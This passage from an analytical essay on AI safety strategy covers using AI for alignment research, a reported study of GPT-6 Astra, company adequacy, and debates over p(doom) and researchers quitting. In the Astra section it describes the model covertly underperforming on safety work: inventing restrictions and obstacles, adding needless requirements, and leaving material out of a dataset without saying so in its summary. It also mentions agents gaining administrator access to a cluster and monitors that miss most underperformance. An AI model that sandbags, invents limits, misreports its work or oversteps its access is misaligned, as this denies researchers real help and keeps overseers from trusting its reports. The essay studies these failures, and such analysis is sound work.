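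Greenblatt objected in a comment on the checklist that this isn't a clear exit plan. He doubted that anyone had promising research that would solve alignment perfectly. He preferred to aim for AI no more capable than the best human experts but trustworthy enough for people to defer to, even on questions where they can't check its answers. He also wanted more than three years with such systems before anyone had to build much smarter ones to stay competitive.

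The route therefore depends partly on governments, since a company with a lead of a few months can't give itself three years. Anthropic likewise accepts that aligning a human-level model may be enormously slow and expensive, and that bumpers would then work only if competition and regulation left developers enough time.

### Judging research that people could not have produced

The central objection to using AI to do alignment research is that people must judge work they couldn't have done themselves. A misaligned AI researcher can do the work badly, and the flaws may end up in the next model. Good safety research therefore depends on already having an aligned AI researcher, which the research was supposed to produce.

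Supporters answer that checking work is usually easier than producing it, as Christiano argued against Yudkowsky. This is convincing for results that people can test directly. If an AI finds a question that makes another model misbehave, anyone can ask the question and see whether it does. Developers can test many security flaws the same way. To look useful, an AI would have to supply some genuine results of this kind, even if it hid the most important ones.

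A claim that no flaw exists is much harder to check than a claim that one does. Anthropic wants researchers who know all of its tests to try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, since a model could be misaligned in many other ways. It is even harder to check whether a method would align a superintelligence.

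Asking a second AI for its opinion doesn't always help. When one AI accuses another of deception, people have to decide which to believe, and the more persuasive argument may be false. Karnofsky considered it an open question how often people would be unable to settle such disputes. He added that if people were overwhelmed by disputes they couldn't judge, this would at least be good evidence that misalignment was a serious problem.

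Random audits have a similar weakness. If AI researchers spoil 1% of their results and people audit 100 results at random, there is a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one spoiled result. But if the auditors recognize only one spoiled result in ten, the chance that they catch at least one drops to about 10%. The benefit of more auditing therefore depends heavily on whether people know what bad work looks like.

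Failed projects are especially hard to check. If an AI reports that it tried a promising method for a week and couldn't make it work, somebody may have to repeat the week's work to find out whether it made a real effort. A misaligned AI could slow the field for years this way without publishing a false result.

### How Astra underperformed on safety research

OpenAI's study of covert underperformance, published on November 4, 2026, found something close to this in GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20. Researchers had complained that Astra kept adding unnecessary requirements, abandoning solutions that worked and describing obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on how models sabotage work, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

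OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

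To find out how much of the gap was visible in Astra's behavior or written reasoning, OpenAI removed more and more of the runs.

| Runs included | Gap between capabilities and safety tasks |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without explicit decisions to hide that it was withholding help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

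Nearly four-fifths of the gap remained after OpenAI removed the cases where Astra openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back. A monitor that checks only for such statements would miss most of the problem.

The last row suggests that ethical doubt contributed to Astra's poor work. But Astra may have expressed doubt most often on tasks it would have done badly anyway, so removing the runs where it did so doesn't prove that doubt was the cause. OpenAI found that telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits the company's leading explanation, that the model had become too cautious.

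The problem also appeared in ordinary work. In 0.25% of requests from OpenAI's employees for help with safety and alignment, Astra wrote down a decision to secretly withhold help, compared with 0.11% of requests for capabilities work. These low rates may understate the problem, since most of the gap in the experiment appeared without any such written decision. In one case, Astra left material out of a dataset that a researcher had asked for and decided not to mention this in its summary.

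OpenAI could not identify the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders used in that training tended to score covert underperformance more favorably than open refusal or full effort. One set of training examples also made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted that set's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but other experiments did not show that the examples alone had produced it.

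People disagreed about how alarming this was. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Nate Soares saying that such a surprise means developers have no idea what is going on inside the model and should back off. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought Astra was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would have said it didn't want to help.

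The evidence favors roon's account of the motive. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence its own release or strategically obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. But Nanda's point matters more for a company that wants AI to do its alignment research, because a researcher who quietly leaves out work is unreliable whatever the reason. If the completion rates carried over directly into speed, an AI that made capabilities research five times as fast would make safety research only about three times as fast.

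The study is also a small success for testing and correction. People noticed the problem, built a test for it and can use the same test on later models. They noticed partly because another model could do the work that Astra said it couldn't. If every available model had shared the fault, researchers might have concluded that the project was impossible.

OpenAI's broader assessment also missed the problem. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That could be true even though Astra was worse at safety research, because testing whether a model breaks rules doesn't show whether it makes an honest effort. A company therefore needs tests of the research itself before it relies on AI for alignment research.

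### What a company would need

Even with good tests, a company has to act on the results. In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published his answer in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He described several grades of performance on each dimension and thought no existing project was close to adequate overall.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considered adequate | Public evidence from 2026 |
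| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | OpenAI cancelled a model over safety concerns, but also dismissed three safety researchers in disputed circumstances |
| Closure | Everyone on the project agrees to keep its ideas secret, and people learn only what they need to know | Anthropic withheld evidence about its research methods from the public |
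| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the project's work without an unusual effort | OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding catastrophe first and aim to act on what humanity would want after careful reflection | Several leaders have publicly rejected surrendering human control to AI |
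| Alignment mindset | The project treats alignment as most of the work and builds the least capable AI that will do the job | Companies keep releasing more capable general-purpose models |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Leading companies are probably months apart |

On this evidence, no company is adequate in resources or alignment mindset. The other four criteria are harder to judge from outside. Yudkowsky's standards for secrecy and security also depend on his expectation that a project would spend at least a year with an AI it couldn't yet use safely but that a thief could quickly make lethal. Someone who expects danger to grow gradually could accept somewhat weaker standards.

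Security has become stricter since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now requires its highest level of safeguards for work involving Astra, and it paused many training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. Bowman wanted protection against the most determined government attackers by the time AI was close to starting an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt thought companies would need it sooner, once AI made capabilities research more than five times as fast, because a stolen model would give the thief the same speedup.

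There is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept delays. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the company's decision to slow work on Astra as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also paused training on its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards.

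The dismissals suggest the opposite, though the facts are disputed. The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026) that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

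Transformer reported that Korbak had publicly warned in September that Astra was becoming harder to monitor through its written reasoning. That doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him. But all three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, this route has a serious problem, because employees' complaints first revealed Astra's poor work on safety research.

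The case also shows how two of Yudkowsky's dimensions can conflict. Closure requires a company to keep its methods secret, but outsiders can't tell whether its leaders deserve trust without knowing something about those methods. Bowman thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't solve directly was the lack of widely trusted outside organizations to judge safety cases. Companies can do a little of this judging for one another. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for misaligned behavior that year. But competitors have commercial reasons to keep secrets from each other, so an independent auditor with strict confidentiality rules could see more.

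Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest dimension to improve, because leaders who lack it can't tell which experts have it. People have the same difficulty judging an AI researcher more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky's answer was that a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, which is little use to anyone who doesn't already share his views. Bowman proposed a more practical check for a company's safety policy. If a competitor adopted the policy and put someone who dismisses the risks of advanced AI in charge of it, a good policy would still keep the competitor safe, or at least make its failures obvious to everyone.

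No policy of this kind can give a company a two-year lead. Merging with a rival might extend the lead, but Yudkowsky warned that a combined project would be only as secret and secure as its weaker half. In an essay on OpenAI's alignment research blog, even the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards.

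## Choosing what to work on when the odds are poor

People who think every route to safe AI is unlikely to succeed still have to decide where to put their effort. Expected value gives them a reason to keep working, because raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth as much, on average, as saving eight million of the world's eight billion people. But the work would change the outcome in only one case in a thousand, and many people find it hard to devote a career to work with those odds.

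### Dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that such people measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log-odds of survival, a gain he called "dignity". He wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose and that MIRI's new strategy was to help it "die with dignity". The announcement was partly an April Fools' joke, but most of the reasoning was serious.

If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds in bits are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A one-percentage-point increase from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, while an increase from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 bits.

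Yudkowsky chose this scale because he pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom, good work hardly changes the probability, but it moves humanity closer to the steep part, where further work raises the probability much more. Work worth a tenth of a bit raises a 50% chance by 1.7 percentage points and a 1% chance by only 0.07 points. But about 66 such contributions would together raise a 1% chance to 50%.

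One of his examples was interpretability research. He expected that it might at best let someone warn a company's managers that a model could be planning to deceive them, and that the managers would carry on anyway. He still thought humanity would be better off with the warning. If he turned out to be too pessimistic about some other part of the problem, people who had done this kind of work could take advantage of that.

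People who take dignity literally as a goal, and so try to maximize the log-odds of survival, can make the wrong choice. A reader compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better for survival because it averages 0.55%. But its log-odds average about −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the fixed chance, so someone maximizing dignity would turn it down. They might also avoid finding out how bad the situation is, because when survival is unlikely, learning the truth lowers the log-odds on average.

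Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should risk only part of her money each time, and should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all her money and a 49% chance of losing it. On this view, dignity, measured in log-odds, is a guide for the intermediate steps, while the real goal is still the probability of survival. The two measures can rank options differently only when gambles are involved. A project that is certain to raise the probability also raises the log-odds, so most researchers choosing between projects would rank them the same way on either scale.

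Yudkowsky also used the idea to argue against desperate measures. He thought extreme or unethical schemes would not save the world, and that people who lied about how much hope there was would not be believed when they needed others to cooperate.

The effect on motivation seems to vary a lot. One reader replied that trying to die with dignity felt like giving up and that he would not fight as hard for it. Another said the post had helped convince him to start working on alignment.

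### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal of maximizing log-odds but disliked the name "dying with dignity", which made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly looks for her "outs", the draws by either player that would still let her win. She then plays as if one of them will happen, because otherwise she loses whatever she does.

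Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset. He pointed out that a player has to find an out before playing to it. For AI, that could mean spending most of one's time looking for alignment methods that might work, unusually talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time.

One danger is that people choose a comfortable assumption and call it an out. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who reasons "if this is false we are doomed anyway, so I may as well assume it" rarely stops at one assumption. Someone might assume that alignment is easy, that the leading companies will cooperate and that China will join them. If each is 20% likely and they are independent, that person is planning for a world that is 0.8% likely.

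Ladish shared this concern and distinguished such assumptions from tasks that any success would require. For example, if every successful route needs reliable tests for deception, working on those tests makes sense even if the rest of the route is unlikely to work, because researchers don't have to guess which route will succeed.

Players can also overlook an out. One reader noted that the next few turns may go less badly than expected, in which case a sensible ordinary move is usually better than a desperate one. Suppose there is a 2% probability that the situation is hopeless without a bold scheme, and that the scheme would give humanity a 50% chance of winning in that case. The scheme then adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. But if there is also a 20% probability that matters are much better than the scheme's inventor believes, and the scheme would lower the chance of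 success in that case from 60% to 50%, it takes away two points. Pessimists are especially likely to miss this loss because they pay little attention to the milder cases.

MIRI has changed its view of which routes could still succeed, and now campaigns for the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2021. It has written that its staff should drop an old belief or strategy if it turns out to be wrong.

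### Gloom that fulfils itself

Cooperation between companies or governments, unlike the order of a deck of cards, depends on what the players believe about it. This is why Andrew Critch warned Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling.

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too. Suppose two governments each see a 60% chance that the other will hold back, so neither races. Then both come to believe a widely read forecast that puts the chance at 40%. Each now expects to do better by racing, so both race and the forecast comes true. A hopeful forecast could similarly lead two racing governments to hold back.

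Yudkowsky narrowed his claim in response. He thought some of the leading people at companies like DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen after the technology had spread further. He advised anyone who wanted to coordinate to do so, even if it delayed the end of the world by only a year.

Pessimism about alignment doesn't make the technical problem harder, though it may lead some people to stop working on it. A government that believes nobody can control superintelligence also has more reason to seek an agreement. Pessimists who want a halt can therefore be blunt about the technical danger, but they harm their cause if they tell governments that an agreement is impossible when they only mean that it is unlikely.

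In the trust dilemma, a country gets the worst result if it wrongly trusts its rival and holds back alone, so Critch's warning doesn't justify false optimism.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Karnofsky is less gloomy, and has called his position "success without dignity". He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and produces no surprising discoveries, though he doesn't consider that chance good enough. The first AI systems near human level might be fairly easy to align, and could then help with the rest of the problem.

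In 2023 he argued that people in this position need a playbook more than a plan. A plan suits someone who will certainly fail unless they achieve several things, like an entrepreneur starting a company. A playbook is a set of measures that can each help even without the others. People can try several and do more of whatever works. He recommended four such measures.

| Measure | What modest progress could do | What great success could do | Main worry |
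| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Make training feedback accurate enough for the first human-level systems, or catch one model clearly deceiving people | Provide a cheap method that works far above human level | AI may pass human level before anyone has an aligned system to help |
| Standards and monitoring | Give companies commercial reasons to be careful, even through loose voluntary rules | Lead to official rules that governments enforce abroad | Careful developers may slow down while careless ones overtake them |
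| A careful AI company | Pay for safety research and set an example that others can copy | Use a lead of several months for huge amounts of automated alignment research | Outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will behave well |
| Information security | Make stealing a powerful model slow and unreliable | Contain even misaligned AI that is well above human level | A determined government may steal the model anyway |

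Karnofsky considered helping an AI company the riskiest of the four measures, and disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president. He thought personal fit was a reasonable way for most people to choose among them.

Whether a playbook is enough depends on how its measures combine. Suppose it has four independent measures, each with a 20% chance of working. If any one of them would be enough, the chance of success is 59%, and raising one measure to 30% adds five points. If all four have to work, the chance of success is only 0.16%, and the same improvement adds 0.08 points. Raising all four to 30% would increase the chance fivefold, but only to 0.8%. People can work separately on whatever suits them when one success is enough, but when every measure is needed, somebody has to make sure that they all get done.

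Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation is closer to the second case, and they want companies to have plans. Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, wrote that they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its approach to alignment, though they disagreed with using relatively unaligned AI to align other AI. They also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans, with branches for important uncertainties if necessary. Critics can find a missing step more easily in a published plan than in a list of helpful measures.

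The playbook's advantage is that people can revise it as they learn. One reader supported it by distinguishing disaster from doom. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped lead to arms control, and smaller AI disasters might similarly prompt people to act in time unless takeoff is extremely fast. Another reader objected that the playbook doesn't address the possibility that aligned AI speeds up dangerous research more than it helps people make wise decisions. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern and thought modified versions of the same four measures might help.

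### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

A measure's value also depends on how much political will there turns out to be. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, ordered from most political will to least. Each plan is what people could do if that much support existed, so nobody can simply choose Plan A. The letters resemble those in *AI 2040* but don't always mean the same things.

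| Greenblatt's plan | Political will | Time for safety work | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety during the lead |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI |
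| D | Little support, even inside the company | Very little | A small internal team uses limited computing power to get research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

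The overall risk is the sum of each plan's probability multiplied by its risk. An example shows how his conclusion could follow, using invented numbers except for the risks under Plans A and E. Suppose that Plans A to E have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, and that the risks under B, C and D are 15%, 25% and 45%. The overall risk is then about 41%. Plan D contributes 18 percentage points, Plan E 15 and Plan C about 6, while Plans A and B together contribute less than 2.

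With these numbers, work that cuts the risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, lowers the overall risk by 1.8 points. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by only 0.38 points. Campaigners for a treaty would therefore have to almost double the chance of Plan A, from 5% to nearly 10%, to achieve the same reduction. If a small team inside a company can cut the Plan D risk by a tenth more easily than that, Greenblatt is right about where the team should work.

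But people who raise political will might also turn some cases of E into D, some of D into C, and so on, besides moving the world from D to A. If five points of probability moved up one plan at every step, Plan E would lose five points, Plan A would gain five, and the plans in between would keep the same probability. The overall risk would then fall by 5% of the difference between the 75% risk under Plan E and the 7% risk under Plan A, or 3.4 points, whatever the risks under the other plans. That would be a large political change, but it would reduce risk almost twice as much as the improvement to Plan D.

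Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on what another person can change. Work under Plans C and D looks less promising if AI can't do honest alignment research, and OpenAI's finding that Astra secretly did worse work on some safety tasks is a reason to doubt that it can. Work under these plans looks more promising if governments are unlikely to act before superintelligence arrives. Someone who is good at persuading legislators may be of little use to a safety team, regardless of which work is more useful on average.

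### Whether to stop alone

Plans C and D both need people inside the leading companies who take the risk seriously. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argued against the increasingly popular view that those people should leave. In a post called *Against SURA*, he named the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his definition in a long reply. Alexander uses "alignment-pilled" for anyone who takes the alignment problem seriously, and attributes three demands to supporters of SURA:

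- Alignment-pilled companies must stop, even if they expect their competitors to keep racing.
- Alignment-pilled employees should quit, including those who do alignment research and those who think their company is better than its rivals.
- Alignment-pilled countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others continue.

Alexander supports a global pause. He calls this Plan A, which includes both the slowdown in *AI 2040* and a full shutdown, and he calls everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, developers muddle through without a pause. He says people should campaign for a pause while preparing to do as well as possible without one. He argues that if the most careful companies and employees stop, the least careful will build superintelligence.

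Mowshowitz thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. He accepts that SURA would harm Alexander's Plan C if everyone who took the risk seriously followed it completely, but he doubts that a few more resignations would. He thinks it's clear that people who quit while raising the alarm help the public and politicians understand the danger. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but doesn't think every person or group has to, since some can campaign for a pause while others do safety research.

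The effect of a resignation on a company depends on who resigns. If an alignment researcher leaves, the company may lose somebody who would have noticed a fault like Astra's, and may struggle to replace her with anyone as concerned. If a leading capabilities researcher leaves, progress may slow a little. Under Alexander's version of SURA, both should quit, but the alignment researcher has a much better case for staying.

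Researchers also disagree on moral grounds. Mowshowitz thinks that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. Karnofsky defended a version of that excuse in 2023. He pointed out that most people developing AI don't share these worries and so wouldn't stop if the worried people did, and he thought a careful company could do a lot of good while speeding up progress only a little. This is a reasonable argument about consequences if the company's effect on speed really is small, but it doesn't address the objection that taking part is wrong in itself.

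Alexander compared working on frontier AI with using it, because customers also pay for its development. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was confused, because one person's subscription contributes far less than a job building the technology.

The two also disagree about how common the strategy is. Alexander saw a consensus for SURA among effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community. Mowshowitz thinks even a weak version is a minority position.

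### How good a lead would have to be

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander put his overall probability of doom at 25%. He thought "Plan C+", a really good version of his Plan C, would have at least a 90% chance of working, because it would mean a much better world than the one he expects. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Alexander and found it extremely wild to expect developers to solve alignment on their own with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

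In the race model that sets alignment difficulty against the time available, developers need about 3.6 times the median estimate of how long alignment takes to have a 90% chance of finishing. With a one-year lead, AI has to make alignment research 3.6 times as fast if the median is one year at today's speed, and about 29 times as fast if it is eight years. So Alexander's figure is plausible if the remaining problem is fairly small or AI speeds up the work enormously, and Habryka doesn't expect either within a year.

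Habryka's alternative was to stop, but he also thought a country should be willing to risk war if a foreign company was trying to build superintelligence. That would answer the objection that rivals would carry on. Alexander replied that such considerations matter only in the small fraction of cases where the US government takes alignment very seriously and China does not.

If Kokotajlo is right that slowing the United States would slow China too, the United States would lose less by stopping alone than Alexander suggests. Stopping alone would be harder for an individual company, because its American competitors don't depend on it the way Kokotajlo thinks China depends on the United States.

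### Restraint with conditions

A company can choose a middle course between racing and stopping for good by pausing and watching what its competitors do. After OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic respond by holding back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year. Anthropic could release them earlier if OpenAI released an upgrade or anyone else caught up with Opus 5.5. He thought Anthropic could wait because it was ahead at the time.

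Neither company waited long to move on to new models. Anthropic announced its next models on November 9, 2026, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. OpenAI's cancellation may also be weak evidence of whether it would make a larger sacrifice, since Sam Altman described it as a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users.

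Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own while campaigning for legislation. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier, which lists five things AI laws should include and the steps the company has already taken without waiting for those laws. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could help with conditional pauses, because a company that promises to pause if its rivals do needs to know whether they have paused.

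### How beliefs about difficulty reverse the answer

Two people can agree on all the effects of a protest or resignation and still disagree about whether it helps. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and the risk of catastrophe with a pause is 7%. A protest or resignation would raise the chance of a pause to 12%, but it would also anger AI companies or remove careful people from them, which would add one percentage point to the risk if there is no pause.

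If the risk without a pause is 45%, the total risk is 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 45%, or 41.2%. The action raises the total slightly, to 0.12 × 7% + 0.88 × 46%, or 41.3%. If the risk without a pause is 95%, the same action lowers the total from 86.2% to 85.3%, because a pause saves more lives when the alternative is worse.

In this example, the action helps whenever the risk without a pause is above 51%. Alexander's overall figure of 25% would imply a 27% risk without a pause, and the action would then raise the overall risk to about 25.5%. For someone who thinks the risk without a pause is either 45% or 95%, a 12% probability of the higher figure is enough for the action to break even.

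The harm might also be smaller when the situation is worse. A one-point drop from a 55% chance of survival is a loss of about 0.06 bits of dignity. If the action loses the same number of bits when the chance of survival is only 5%, that chance drops by just 0.2 points, and the total risk would fall from 86.2% to 84.6%.

But the result depends just as much on the guesses about the action's effects. If the action raises the risk without a pause by two percentage points instead of one, even somebody who puts that risk at 95% would expect no net change in the overall risk. Alexander thinks SURA could lower the chance of a pause, which would make it harmful at any level of difficulty. Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of SURA to raise that chance and perhaps also to lower the risk without a pause, which would make them helpful at any level.

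People were asking what to do when the odds are poor long before the argument over SURA. Demaree (2021), in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, took Yudkowsky's pessimism as given and asked how to respond. He guessed that research progress grows with the square root of spending, so spending 20 times as much would let researchers do 22 years of work in five. He also suggested export controls, public pressure to slow AI, and American sanctions or even military action against countries that broke the rules. He warned that most of these measures would be costly or destructive if alignment was going well. Demaree no longer endorses the essay, but this warning still applies to any drastic measure.

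The disagreement also wastes effort. *Seth Herd's Shortform* points out that people who think alignment is very hard tell the public to shut AI development down, while those who think it is easier ask for more alignment research, so their messages partly cancel out. Someone replied that the camps don't divide so neatly, because a pessimist may think government involvement would make things worse, and an optimist may still want governments to end the AI race.

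The essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, by a pessimist about alignment, proposes that researchers from the two camps spend several hours comparing their assumptions. It also asks anyone who opposes an international halt to explain why a halt would be worse than what will happen by default, which is fairer than comparing a halt with an ideal alternative.

Researchers can ask legislators whether a resignation changed their minds, and check whether a company's safety work gets worse after people leave. The answers could improve guesses about what effect a protest or resignation has, though they may not settle how hard alignment is.

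## What the probability estimates can and cannot show

Many people in AI safety sum up their view of the game board in one number, "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. p(doom) became news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views and Hubinger supported him, giving his own estimate of more than 10%.

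Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains why outsiders were so alarmed. Inside an AI company, "10%" can express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody elsewhere would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### The estimates side by side

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known researchers but warns that they are hard to compare, because many experts give no time span and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader catastrophe. Yudkowsky's figure below comes from that list. Soares published his in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), so it is older than the others.

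| Who and when | Event | Condition | Time span | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None for this figure, but he calls the risk within three years high | About 50% | Christiano and Wiblin |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation | None given | 7% | His post on Plans A to E |
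| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Almost no political will | None given | 75% | The same post |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | None | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Human extinction | No further progress on alignment | None given | 5–8% | Transformer |
| Alexander, autumn 2026 | "Doom" | None | None given | 25% | Mowshowitz |
| Soares, 2022 | Ruin from misaligned AGI | None | "In our lifetimes" | Over 90% | Soares |
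| Yudkowsky, listed in 2025 | "Doom" | None | None given | Over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Christiano's 50% applies only if developers go as fast as they can, while Alexander's 25% averages over everything that might happen, including a pause. One person could therefore agree with both. For example, if the risk is 50% with the fastest development and 15% otherwise, someone who thinks the fastest development is 29% likely would put the overall risk at about 25%.

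They may also mean different events. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems control what happens on Earth as people do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 25% chance of extinction.

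Time spans are harder to adjust for. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but Hubinger doesn't seem to expect a constant risk. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes him saying that "the risk from present models is low". He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. Most of the risk would then fall around that time, so extending the period beyond it would add much less.

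Some of the differences are real disagreements. Hubinger and Dalrymple both estimate the probability of extinction. Dalrymple's figure is lower, even though it has no end date and assumes no further progress on alignment, both of which should make it higher. Soares and Yudkowsky also disagree with everyone else in the table. Their unconditional figures are higher than Greenblatt's figure for a world with almost no political will.

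### What the surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The team put most questions to only some of them and varied the wording to see how much it affected the answers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one survey question about how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

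Across the survey's questions about outcomes this bad, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. When more than half do so, the median is at least 10%, so the survey can support a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that the median view was something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". That number has some support, but the question with the 5% median also counted outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

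Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not fully explain why the dates were so different.

The respondents also expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. Three years after the survey, OpenAI reported that one of its models had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics. This is a good reason to distrust the respondents' dates and a weaker reason to distrust their risk estimates, though people who had expected decades to prepare might give higher estimates today.

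A newer survey makes the effect of speed explicit. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would directly cause one:

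| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts estimate that rapid progress makes the risk five times as high over the longer periods. These estimates exclude any takeover that kills less than a tenth of humanity, and they predate the Hugging Face attack.

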